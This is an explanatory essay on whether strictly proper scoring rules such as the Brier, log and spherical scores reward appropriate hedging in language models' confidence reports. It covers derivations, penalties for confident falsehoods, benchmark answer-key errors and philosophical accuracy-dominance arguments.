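# Do proper scoring rules reward appropriate hedging in AI confidence reports?

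## Confidence, hedging and scoring rules

A confidence report is the probability an AI system gives that its answer is correct. A scoring rule is a formula that computes a score from this probability and whether the answer was correct. Meteorologists and statisticians developed much of the theory in the 1950s and 1960s, largely for weather forecasts, and researchers now apply it to language models. Its best-known result is that, under a strictly proper scoring rule, a reporter gets the best score on average by stating exactly the probability it holds, without adding confidence or caution.

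Ordinary marking does not reward appropriate hedging. Suppose two systems name the same wrong town as a poet's birthplace, one with 95% confidence and the other with 60%. A marker who only counts right and wrong answers gives both systems a zero, even though a user who sees 60% has much more reason to check the answer than one who sees 95%.

The Brier score does separate them. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better. The 95% report scores 0.9025 and the 60% report scores 0.36. If the town had been right, the order would have flipped, with 0.0025 for the confident system and 0.16 for the cautious one, so a single question is weak evidence about either system. But if each system answered a hundred such questions at the same confidence as before, and both got sixty right, the system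 at 95% would average 0.3625 and the system at 60% would average 0.24, despite their equal accuracy.

Marking answers only as right or wrong can hide large differences in how often models make errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that on a factual test, the older model o4-mini answers 24% of the questions correctly and gpt-5-thinking-mini answers 22%. But o4-mini gives wrong answers to 75% of the questions, compared with 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. The newer model declined to answer about half the time, and the older one almost never did. Declining is a crude confidence report with only two levels, and accuracy gives no credit even for that.

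### What a confidence report states

A confidence report gives the probability that a model's answer is correct. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) distinguishes two numbers that researchers use for this probability. The verbalized score is the probability the model writes out, and the token score is computed from the probabilities the model assigns to the pieces of text in its answer. The two can differ, and comparing them makes sense only if both refer to the same answer and that answer is also the one being marked. Here, "confidence report" always means the verbalized score.

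Two weather forecasters in the same city predict the same event, but two AI systems that answer a question differently are each predicting whether their own answer is correct. A more able system has an easier task, because it is easy to be confident about answers that are nearly always right. A good average score can therefore come from ability as well as from honest confidence.

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of all the answers it marks as 70% likely to be right, 70% are right. Calibration alone doesn't make a system useful. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which covers fast decision models, gives the example of a spam filter that assigns every email a 0.6 probability of being spam. If 60% of the emails are spam, the filter is perfectly calibrated but can't separate spam from other email.

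The filter lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Assigning confidence at random gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. A system can discriminate perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for instance by stating 99% for every right answer and 90% for every wrong one.

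### Strict propriety

Write p for the probability that an answer is right and q for the confidence the system reports. Let S(q, 1) be the loss if the answer turns out right and S(q, 0) the loss if it turns out wrong. The expected loss is then

L(q; p) = p · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0)

and the rule is strictly proper if

L(p; p) < L(q; p) for every q other than p.

In words, any report other than p receives a higher penalty on average. Jolliffe and Stephenson use essentially this form for yes-or-no events in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*. According to Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005), the word "proper" apparently comes from a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy, but the idea goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952.

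If an event has a true chance of 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected Brier loss of 0.21. Reporting 0.9 or 0.5 gives 0.25, so misreporting by 0.2 in either direction adds 0.04. A linear rule, which uses the absolute difference instead of the squared difference, looks just as sensible but is improper. Its expected loss is 0.42 for a report of 0.7, 0.34 for 0.9, and only 0.30 for full certainty. Whenever the true chance is above one half, a report of 100% minimizes the expected loss under this rule.

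A scoring rule is merely proper, rather than strictly proper, if honesty never scores worse than the alternatives but may score no better. Accuracy, which marks each answer right or wrong, fits this description when used to score confidence reports, because it ignores them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* denies that accuracy is a proper scoring rule at all, whereas under Gneiting and Raftery's definition it is proper but not strictly so. Either way, a system scored on accuracy loses nothing by claiming 99% confidence every time.

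In the theory of honest reporting, p is the reporter's own credence, a degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Jolliffe and Stephenson warn that calling it the "true" probability can mislead, because two forecasters may hold different credences about the same event. One can ask a weather forecaster for their credence, but it is unclear which internal quantity in a language model, if any, counts as a belief, so researchers mostly compare the model's reported confidence with how often its answers are correct.

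### Two meanings of "hedging"

The word "hedging" runs all through this literature in two senses that come close to being opposites.

The older technical sense of "hedging" comes from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where people had argued for decades about how to grade forecasts. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier complained that forecasters might let the grading system determine their forecasts, by "hedging" or "playing the system". He observed that it is often easier for forecasters to work out how different forecasts would affect their score than to work out the weather.

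The remedy was the score now named after Brier. The original version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern figure. Brier tried it on ten actual forecasts, which scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who couldn't tell them apart would have done best by giving 30% every time, for a score of 0.42. Brier warned against false certainty, writing that a forecaster who gives only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself".

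Allan Murphy and Edward Epstein discussed hedging in a 1967 note. Jolliffe's *Playing the score* quotes two plausible statements from it that seem to conflict. One is that meteorologists should not hedge, because their probabilities should express their true beliefs. The other is that a meteorologist under a given scoring system "can, and should, be expected to 'hedge'" to get the best score. As Jolliffe points out, the two don't conflict if hedging cannot improve the score, which for probability forecasts means the score must be proper.

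Murphy later defined hedging as any difference between a forecaster's judgement and forecast. Wilson and Ebert, in *What does "hedging" a forecast mean*, give the example of a forecaster who believes an event has a 50% chance but issues a forecast of 20%. Even a forecaster who thinks rain is 70% likely but says flatly that it will rain has hedged under this definition, because the statement overstates the belief. Meteorologists still use the term this way. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) applies it to such flat forecasts and concludes that proper scoring rules "actively discourage hedging".

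In everyday English, to hedge is to avoid committing oneself, so a flat announcement is not a hedge. Linguists use the word in a related sense. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) traces that sense to George Lakoff's 1973 work on words that make a statement fuzzier or less fuzzy, and to Bruce Fraser's later account of hedges as signals of how far a speaker stands behind a claim. AI researchers adopted these meanings. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), for example, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues counted an answer as hedged if it contained wording such as "I think" or "might".

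Their results show why people in AI tend to want more hedging, or at least better-placed hedging. They asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with a key piece of information missing. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge. The wording distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56. The researchers did not ask the models for confidence figures, so the results are evidence only about spontaneous wording.

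So one author can write that proper scoring rules discourage hedging and another that they reward it, and both can be right. Wilson and Ebert nearly make this point about weather forecasts. They note that forecasters who avoid extreme probabilities generally do score better, but that the gain comes from being free to state what they believe. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* uses "hedging" in yet another sense, for reporting 0.5 when the true chance is 0.7, which is underconfidence.

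From here on, "hedging" means expressing uncertainty, whether by a number, a phrase or a refusal to answer. Hedging is appropriate when the uncertainty expressed matches the chance of error. Over-hedging means stating less confidence than one's record of right answers supports. Strategic misreporting, the problem that worried Brier and Murphy, means stating a probability other than one's own in order to score better.

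Strategic misreporting can produce too much caution as easily as too much confidence. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) examines contests in which only the top scorer wins. A weak forecaster may gain by exaggerating, because extreme forecasts sometimes produce a winning score. A strong forecaster who is far ahead may instead move every probability toward the middle to protect the lead. Proper scoring rules do not prevent this, because they make honest reporting the best way to maximize the expected score, and these forecasters are trying to come first.

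Forecasters also have motives for misreporting that don't come from the score, and a scoring rule can at best outweigh these motives, not remove them. Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Probability Forecasts*, collected 689 completed questionnaires from forecasters at the US National Weather Service. About half of the forecasters were affected by their impressions of how the public read their rain probabilities. Some moved their forecasts toward a definite yes or no, and others moved them toward the long-run average for the place and season.

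### Three uses of a scoring rule

Gneiting and Raftery describe how scoring rules can be used to evaluate forecasts, encourage honest ones, and fit statistical models. Work on AI confidence uses them for all three purposes, often in the same paper, but each purpose has different requirements.

The case for proper scores needs the fewest assumptions when the scores are used only for measurement. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, argue for using proper scores even when they won't affect anyone's behaviour. Under an improper score, a forecast can have a worse expected score than a rival even when outcomes follow the first forecast's probabilities, which makes the score inconsistent as a measure of forecast quality. This argument needs no assumption about forecasters' motives, or even about whether a "true" probability exists.

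ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used the Brier score in this way. They put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and asked for an answer and a probability each time. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always reports 25% can expect a score of 0.1875. Five of the fifteen models did worse than that. The paper also stresses that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. That claim is weaker than it sounds, since its Brier score and that of the winner, Claude Opus 4.6, both round to 0.103, and the Brier score measures more than calibration. The five models below the guesser are the more telling result.

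A proper scoring rule gives a reporter a reason to be honest only if the reporter knows the rule, cares about its average score and has a credence to report. Bröcker and Smith recount that Good suggested tying the funding of the UK's weather service to its score, which would have given the service a motive. A language model taking a test, by contrast, is scored after it answers, and the score by itself doesn't change the model. ffrench-Constant and colleagues describe the Brier score as aligning incentives with honest reporting, but in their benchmark the incentive falls mainly on developers, who may use the results to choose or adjust their models.

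In training, the developer computes the score of each report and adjusts the model's parameters so that reports with better scores become more likely, which doesn't require the model to have any motive to score well. *AlphaBet* (2026), which concerns language models that forecast events, describes proper scoring rules as both "an evaluation criterion and a training signal". Gneiting and Raftery give the statistical reason to expect this training to work. As the data grow without limit, the parameters with the best average score under a strictly proper rule approach the true ones. This argument assumes that some setting of the parameters is true, that the procedure finds the best setting, and that the data keep coming from the same source. Developers of language models cannot take any of these assumptions for granted.

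*AlphaBet* also identifies a limit that applies to all three uses. It distinguishes an information gap from a reporting gap. The information gap is the difference between what the available evidence supports and what the material the system has gathered supports. The reporting gap is the difference between what that material supports and what the system states. A strictly proper scoring rule gives the best expected score only to the report that closes the reporting gap, so a system that has gathered poor evidence can hedge exactly as much as that evidence warrants and still be of little help.

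Whether proper scoring rules reward appropriate hedging is partly a mathematical question about which reports score best on average and how heavily each rule penalises the others. It is also a question about existing systems, which may be overconfident or hedge too much. In *ConfidenceBench*, the weakest model was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling words from books. Strong models over-hedged on questions with practically unknowable answers, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, stating 25% confidence even though they picked the right option far more often than that. It also matters whether calibration carries over to new conditions, because a system whose confidence matches its accuracy on one set of questions, under one prompt, may lose that match when the questions or the prompt change.

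## Choosing a scoring rule by what it charges for confident falsehoods

Strict propriety determines which report gets the best expected score, but not how much worse the other reports score. Infinitely many rules are strictly proper, and they differ most in how they penalize wrong answers stated with near certainty. Some rules penalize a false answer given at 99.9% confidence hardly more than one given at 95%. Others penalize it more than twice as much, and a handful of such answers can decide the ranking on a whole test.

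### Three scores for a right-or-wrong answer

Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, observe that researchers use only a few of these rules in practice, chiefly the Brier, log and spherical scores. With q as the reported confidence, the losses are:

| Score | Loss if the answer is right, S(q, 1) | Loss if the answer is wrong, S(q, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | (1 − q)² | q² |
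| Log | −ln q | −ln(1 − q) |
| Spherical | 1 − q/r | 1 − (1 − q)/r |

Here r = √(q² + (1 − q)²). *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) lists the same three scores for a language model's stated confidence, but omits the leading 1 from the spherical score. Adding that constant doesn't change which report is best, and with it a fully confident right answer has zero loss under all three rules.

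The Brier and log scores are both in everyday use. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open scores its forecasters with Brier, while Metaculus uses log. The spherical score comes from psychology and is much rarer.

### Why an honest report does best

The proof for the Brier score takes three lines of algebra. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected loss from reporting q is

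L(q; p) = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= p − 2pq + q²
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) doesn't contain q, so the reporter can't change it. The term (q − p)² is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so only the honest report minimizes expected loss.

For the log score the expected loss is

L(q; p) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

and its slope as q changes is

dL/dq = −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (q − p) / (q(1 − q))

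The denominator is positive for any q between 0 and 1, so the slope has the same sign as q − p. The loss falls while q is below p and rises once q is above it, so its only minimum is at q = p. If p is 0 or 1, the loss keeps falling as q approaches p.

A geometric argument shows that the spherical score is proper. If one arrow runs from the origin to (p, 1 − p) and another runs from the origin to (q, 1 − q), the expected loss is 1 minus the product of the first arrow's length and the cosine of the angle between them. The loss is smallest when the arrows point in the same direction, which happens only when q = p because each pair of coordinates adds up to 1.

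A similar calculation shows why the linear rule, which scores a report by its absolute error, is improper. Its expected loss is

L(q; p) = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + (1 − 2p)q

which is a straight line in q, so the lowest point is always at one end (unless p is exactly one half, when every report does equally well). At p = 0.6 the best report is 1, which is complete certainty in an answer that is wrong four times in ten.

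Under a linear score, raising the reported confidence by one percentage point lowers the loss by 0.01 if the answer is right and raises it by 0.01 if the answer is wrong, whatever the starting point. If the answer is more likely right than wrong, every increase lowers the expected loss, so the best report is 100%. Under the Brier score, each further increase lowers the loss by less if the answer is right and raises it by more if the answer is wrong. At a reported confidence of q, the loss falls at a rate of 2(1 − q) if the answer is right and rises at a rate of 2q if it is wrong. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, p for right and 1 − p for wrong, these rates balance exactly at q = p.

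Bickel (2010), in *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education*, describes how a linear rule would affect exams in which students assign probabilities to the possible answers. A student who gives an answer an 85% chance and one who gives it 51% would both do best to write 100%, so the instructor couldn't tell them apart. Two students at 51% and 49% would write opposite answers and get very different marks, although they know almost the same amount.

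### Savage's construction

In 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage published a general method for constructing strictly proper rules. Gneiting and Raftery give a rigorous version for yes-or-no outcomes that uses rewards. The version below reverses the signs to give losses.

Start with any strictly convex function G on the interval from 0 to 1. Its graph bends upwards throughout, so a tangent line touches it at one point and lies below it everywhere else. Write G′(q) for the slope at q, and define the losses as

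S(q, 1) = −G(q) − (1 − q)G′(q)
S(q, 0) = −G(q) + qG′(q)

Weighting these by p and 1 − p gives the expected loss:

L(q; p) = −[G(q) + (p − q)G′(q)]

The expression in brackets is the height at p of the tangent to the curve at q. The tangent lies below the curve except where it touches, so that height is less than G(p) unless q = p. The expected loss is therefore lowest only when q = p.

Setting G to q² − q gives the Brier score, q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) gives the log score, and r − 1 gives the spherical score. Any other strictly convex curve would give another strictly proper rule. Gneiting and Raftery also prove the converse, that every strictly proper rule for a yes-or-no outcome has this form, provided that its losses are finite except perhaps for reports of exactly 0 or 1. Waghmare and Ziegel trace the idea back to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy.

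The construction also gives the price of a misreport. Subtracting the honest loss, −G(p), from L(q; p) leaves

excess loss = G(p) − G(q) − (p − q)G′(q)

which is the vertical gap, at p, between the curve and the tangent drawn at q. A sharply bent curve pulls away from its tangents quickly, so misreports cost a lot wherever G bends most. Choosing a scoring rule amounts to choosing where to put the bend.

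### What a misreport costs

For the Brier score the excess loss is (p − q)², as the algebra above already showed. For the log score it is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure from information theory of how far one probability distribution is from another.

The two systems in the earlier example are both right 60% of the time, but one states 60% confidence and the other 95%. Overconfidence raises the Brier loss from 0.24 to 0.3625, an increase of about 50%. It raises the log loss from 0.673 to 1.229, an increase of more than 80%.

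The opposite mistake is a system that is right 95% of the time but reports 0.6. Putting the two side by side shows how each rule treats overconfidence and over-hedging of the same size:

| Score | Excess loss: true chance 0.6, report 0.95 | Excess loss: true chance 0.95, report 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.123 | 0.123 |
| Log | 0.556 | 0.333 |
| Spherical | 0.101 | 0.133 |

The rules use different scales, so penalties are only comparable within each row. The Brier score penalizes the two mistakes equally. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) recounts Savage's proof that, for a yes-or-no outcome, the Brier score and its rescaled versions are the only strictly proper rules that always do so. The log score penalizes this overconfidence about two thirds more than the over-hedging. The spherical score penalizes the over-hedging more, which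 makes it an odd choice for someone whose main worry is confident falsehoods.

The curvature of G explains the pattern. For a small misreport, the excess loss is roughly half the curvature of G at p times (q − p)². The Brier score's curvature is constant, while the log score's is 1/(p(1 − p)), which grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. Under the log score, a misreport of a tenth of a percentage point therefore adds about 25 times as much excess loss near 99% as near 50%. The spherical score's curvature is greatest at p = 0.5.

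Over-hedging worsens the expected score under all three rules, so 0.5 is not a safe default. The penalty for reporting 0.5 is small when the system is close to guessing and grows as the true chance moves away from 0.5. At a true chance of 0.6, reporting 0.5 instead of 0.6 raises the expected Brier loss from 0.24 to 0.25 and the expected log loss from 0.673 to 0.693. At 0.9, it raises the Brier loss from 0.09 to 0.25 and the log loss from 0.325 to 0.693. At 0.99, the Brier loss is about 25 times that of an honest report.

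A report of 0.5 guarantees the same loss whether the answer turns out right or wrong. That can appeal to a person who dislikes risk, and the proofs above don't hold for such a person because they assume that the reporter cares only about the average loss. Bickel's 2007 paper cites a 1971 calculation by Murphy and Winkler. With a certain kind of risk aversion (quadratic utility), a forecaster who believes 0.9 does best under the quadratic score, which is equivalent to Brier, by reporting only about 0.64. Bickel modelled risk aversion differently and found that the shift was minor in many situations. It was usually smallest under the log score, which is surprising because that rule's losses have no upper limit.

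### Wrong at 99.9%

The next table gives the loss for a single false answer. The figures in brackets divide that loss by the loss for saying 0.5, to put the rules on a common scale. Bickel uses this scale in the 2007 paper, where every rule gives complete knowledge one fixed score and complete ignorance another.

| Stated confidence in a false answer | Brier | Log | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.640 (2.6) | 1.61 (2.3) | 0.757 (2.6) |
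| 0.95 | 0.903 (3.6) | 3.00 (4.3) | 0.947 (3.2) |
| 0.99 | 0.980 (3.9) | 4.61 (6.6) | 0.990 (3.4) |
| 0.999 | 0.998 (4.0) | 6.91 (10.0) | 0.999 (3.4) |

When the stated confidence in a false answer rises from 80% to 99.9%, the Brier loss rises from 0.64 to just under its maximum of 1. The log loss rises from 1.61 to 6.91, and each further tenfold cut in the stated chance of error adds another 2.3. At a stated confidence of 100%, the log loss is infinite. If both scores are scaled to give the same loss at 50%, the log score is slightly milder than Brier for a false answer at any confidence between 50% and about 89%, and its reputation for severity comes entirely from the range above that.

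Suppose a system states 99.9% confidence in every answer and is right 99% of the time. It makes ten times as many errors as its stated confidence implies. Stating 99% would give an expected Brier loss of 0.0099, and stating 99.9% adds only 0.00008, less than 1% of that. No ordinary test could detect so small a difference. Under the log score, stating 99% gives an expected loss of 0.056, and stating 99.9% adds 0.014, an increase of a quarter. The Brier score therefore gives a developer almost no reason to correct the overconfidence, even if the difference between one error in a hundred and one in a thousand matters to users.

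The log score gives an infinite loss to a false claim reported at 100%, so most people who use it clip the reports, lowering any above a set ceiling to that ceiling and raising any below a set floor to that floor. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained a language model to forecast news events and clipped its probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999. This limits the loss to about 6.9, and they acknowledge that it penalizes extreme overconfidence less than the unclipped rule would.

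The ceiling determines how much clipping reduces the penalty for confident falsehoods. Without clipping, a system that always reports 100% but is right 99% of the time has an infinite log loss. With a ceiling of 99.9%, it loses only 0.014 more per answer than if it honestly reported 99%, and with a ceiling of 99.9999%, it loses 0.082 more. Clipping also means the rule is no longer strictly proper near 0% and 100%. All reports at or above the ceiling have the same loss, so under a 99.9% ceiling, a system that is right 99.99% of the time gains nothing by reporting that figure instead of 100%. Anyone who publishes a log score should therefore publish the ceiling too, since two teams with different ceilings are using different rules.

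Bickel's exams include a kind of clipping that students control. Anyone who assigns zero to the correct answer scores minus infinity and must either drop the class or fail it. Students can avoid this by signing a "safe harbor statement", which replaces each zero with a small probability of their choosing, such as 0.001. The statement doesn't change probabilities that are tiny but above zero. When students insist that they are certain, Bickel asks questions such as whether they have ever transposed answers on a multiple-choice exam. Some real chance of error almost always remains, so an honest report is almost never exactly 100%.

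*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant and colleagues) let language models report complete certainty by prompting them for a number from 0 to 100, with 100 defined as certain. Under an unclipped log score, one wrong answer at 100 would have made a model's average loss over all 200 questions infinite. The log score would also have mattered a great deal for the worst performer, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, because nearly all its reports were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%. Across that upper range, the Brier loss for a false answer varies only between 0.64 and 1, so it is hard to tell from the model's score of 0.367 whether it typically claimed 85% or 99.9%.

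### How often the choice changes the ranking

On a single question with two possible outcomes, all three scores improve as the probability given to the actual outcome goes up, so they rank the reports in the same order, as Bickel (2007) points out. The rankings can differ when scores are averaged over several questions, because the rules differ in how many good reports it takes to make up for a terrible one.

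Merkle and Steyvers compared ten people who had forecast the same 21 yes-or-no questions about world events on a public website. They ranked the forecasters by Brier score and by log score, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.15, where 1 would mean the same order. One forecaster, who tended to give extreme probabilities, some of which were wrong, came third under Brier and last under log.

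Bickel's 2007 data suggest the opposite. Over five years, 1,030 Stanford students took a 15-question exam and assigned probabilities to four possible answers for each question. Ranking their total scores by the quadratic rule or the log rule gave almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.991. The website's rank correlation is less stable because it comes from only ten forecasters. But the students also knew their exam would be marked with the log score, so they had good reason to avoid extreme probabilities, and the two rules produce similar rankings when nobody reports extreme probabilities. A language model that has had no such warning, and that often says 99% or 100%, probably resembles the website's forecasters more than the students.

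Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scoring rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Every proper rule ranks a perfectly honest and fully informed forecaster first, but the rules differ in which flaws they penalize more.

### Matching the rule to the job

The log score suits work where the main danger is a rare, extremely confident error and the difference between 99% and 99.9% confidence matters in practice. It needs enough questions for such errors to show up, a published ceiling, and an answer key that somebody has checked.

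The last requirement is hard to meet because benchmark answer keys contain errors. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026) reports that 221 of the 4,308 fixed-answer English questions used to build its Korean speech benchmarks, or 5.1%, had faulty keys. The rate was 0.1% on a set of reasoning problems, 2.8% on the trivia set TriviaQA, and 13.4% on Web Questions, where many answers were out of date or too loosely specified. These figures are approximate because language models, rather than people, verified the corrections. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) observes that such errors persist because developers seldom revise a benchmark's answers after release and often copy them into new benchmarks.

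Now suppose that two systems answer all 1,000 trivia questions correctly, one stating 99.9% confidence and the other 90%. If the answer key is correct, the more confident system wins under any proper rule. If the key is wrong on 28 questions, the TriviaQA rate, both systems have 28 correct answers marked wrong. The more confident system still wins under the Brier rule, with an average loss of 0.028 against 0.032. Under the log rule, the errors in the key make the over-hedging system win, with an average loss of 0.167 against 0.194.

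Under the log score, a single wrongly marked question adds 4.6 more to the surer system's penalty than to its rival's. Each correctly marked question narrows that gap by only about 0.10, so the surer system needs 44 of them to catch up. Under the Brier score it needs 19. If it had reported 100% confidence, it would still need only 19 under Brier, but it could never catch up under an unclipped log score.

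Both rules reward an accurate estimate of the chance of being *marked* right, so in this example the best report under either is 97.2%, even for a system that is never wrong. The problem grows as systems improve, because faulty questions then make up a larger share of the apparent errors. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes a manual check of every error that leading models made on a group of well-known benchmarks. On most of the original versions, more than half of the errors came from wrong labels or badly written questions, and on one the share was 93%. The answers with the worst log losses are therefore the first to check by hand before concluding that a strong model is overconfident.

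The Brier score is the better default when the answer key is unverified, when the test is short, or when models may answer "100%". Its cap keeps any one question from dominating the average, and its excess loss is easy to explain because it depends only on the size of the misreport. But the score barely distinguishes between confidence levels near 100%, so a developer who relies on it should separately count the false answers given above 99%.

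Some of the usual arguments for the log score do not apply to confidence reports. Bickel (2010) favours it for exams mainly because it is the only proper rule that depends solely on the probability given to the correct answer when a question has more than two possible answers. A confidence report has only two outcomes, right and wrong, so the probability of one determines the other and every rule has this property.

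If neither the Brier score nor the log score is suitable, another rule can be designed. Merkle and Steyvers use the beta family, in which two parameters, α and β, determine where on the scale misreports are penalized most heavily. Setting both to 1 gives the Brier score, and setting both to 0 gives the log score. Making α larger than β puts the weight on high-confidence reports, and so in effect on decisions that require high confidence. But a strictly proper rule can still hardly reward honesty. Merkle and Steyvers found that with α = 30 and β = 90, a forecaster who always said 0.85 would get practically the same score as one who always said 0.5. It is therefore worth calculating an unfamiliar rule's excess loss for a few plausible misreports, as in the tables above, before adopting it.

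Damani and colleagues used the Brier score in their training reward because adding an unbounded score, such as the log score, to a reward for correctness can give a wrong answer a higher total reward than a right one. Turtel and colleagues trained a forecasting model without combining rewards in this way and found little difference in overall accuracy between the two rules. Training with either rule lowered the model's Brier loss from 0.186 to 0.165. But they used the clipped log score, so their experiment can't show what effect the full penalty for confident falsehoods would have had.

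## Judging whether accuracy is the right thing to reward

The Brier, log and spherical scores all reward closeness to the truth. A stated probability scores better the closer it is to 1 if the answer is right, or to 0 if the answer is wrong. Philosophers call this closeness gradational accuracy, and they apply it to credences as well as to reports of them. A proper score therefore misses anything valuable about a state of belief that accuracy leaves out.

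In *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009), Joyce contrasts guesses with estimates. A near miss is no better than any other wrong guess, but an estimate is better the closer it is to the true value. If a true claim has the value 1 and a false claim has the value 0, then 1/4 is a good estimate of the value of "the top card of this shuffled deck is a spade", but a hopeless guess, because the value can only be 0 or 1. Joyce treats credences as estimates. On this view, a third party can use a score to assess someone's credences whether or not that person is trying to score well.

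### Why incoherent credences lose

Credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability, which require the credences in a claim and its negation to add up to 1. Suppose a language model gives its answer an 80% chance of being right and, in a separate conversation, gives the same answer a 40% chance of being wrong. The table adds the Brier losses of these two credences and compares the total with that of a coherent pair.

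| Probability of right, of wrong | Total loss if right | Total loss if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.4 | 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 | 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 |

The coherent pair scores better by 0.02 whichever way the answer turns out, so it dominates the incoherent pair. On a graph, the two possible truths are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent pairs lie on the line between them. Moving from a point off the line to the nearest point on it shortens the distance to both ends.

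Joyce argued in 1998 that every incoherent set of credences has this defect under any reasonable measure of accuracy. The 2009 paper concedes that some of the original conditions on a reasonable measure were poorly justified and stronger than necessary. It proves a new version for sets of claims of which exactly one is true. The measure must be finite and continuous, it must give a better score whenever credences move closer to the truth, and no coherent set may be dominated under it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives a related theorem for continuous, strictly proper measures. Under these measures, every incoherent set is dominated by some coherent set, and no coherent set is dominated.

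The linear rule shows why the choice of accuracy measure matters. If exactly one of three suspects is guilty, a coherent believer might give each a credence of 1/3, for a total linear loss of 4/3 whoever did it. Someone who gives all three suspects a credence of 0, which is logically absurd, has a loss of only 1.

In 2016, Richard Pettigrew developed the argument into a general theory in which accuracy is the only fundamental source of value in credences. To identify the right measures of accuracy, he drew on Frank Ramsey's remark that if someone has the same degree of belief that each yellow toadstool is unwholesome, the best degree is the proportion that are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* describes a later version by Williams and Pettigrew. If a believer gives the same credence to three claims and two are true,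 the most accurate shared credence must be 2/3. Together with continuity and the assumption that losses add up across claims, this requirement yields exactly the strictly proper measures. The linear rule violates the requirement because its best shared credence would be 1.

Dominance does not determine how much to hedge. A system that states one probability for its answer is always coherent if it assigns the remainder to the answer being wrong. A report of 99% is never dominated by one of 60%, because the 99% report scores better if the answer is right.

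Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson found a case in which dominance seems to lead away from the evidence. Someone knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, but has credences of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Every pair that dominates theirs under the Brier score changes the 0.7, the figure the evidence supports. The sensible repair, 0.7 and 0.3, doesn't dominate their pair because it does worse if the coin lands tails. But it has the lower expected loss given the known chance, 0.42 against 0.51. The case for appropriate hedging therefore depends on expected accuracy, and hence on strict propriety.

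Another difficulty, which Aaron Bronfman raised and Joyce discusses, is that the recommended replacements for the same incoherent credences may depend on the measure. In the example above, 0.69 and 0.31 dominate the model's figures under the Brier score but not under the log score. Joyce replies that the difficulty disappears if only one measure is correct in a given context; someone running a test has already chosen a measure.

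### Does strict propriety assume what it should prove?

Joyce's main argument for strict propriety is that a coherent believer should not expect some other credence to be more accurate than their own. A person with a credence of 0.6 who measures accuracy by the linear rule expects a credence of 1 to do better, so by their own standard they have a reason not to rely on what they believe. Joyce compares this to saying "It is raining, but I don't believe it is."

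The argument also depends on the premise that any coherent credence could be the rational one to hold. Joyce supports it by imagining someone who knows the objective chances and nothing else relevant. If the chance of rain is 0.6, their credence should be 0.6, so a measure that treats 0.6 as defective must be wrong.

Critics have attacked both steps. Alan Hájek objected that not every claim has an objective chance. Mathematical claims are an obvious exception, and AI tests contain many of them. Patrick Maher defended the linear rule as a natural measure, and Joyce replied with a version of the three-suspects example.

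The dominance argument faces a charge of circularity because it is supposed to show that credences should be coherent, yet strict propriety already protects coherent credences but not incoherent ones. The encyclopedia's supplement describes a mischievous god who convinces someone that a certain incoherent set of credences is the only rational response to their evidence. Reasoning like Joyce's would then protect that set too. Restricting the argument to coherent credences would block this, but the restriction is unjustified until someone has shown that credences should be coherent.

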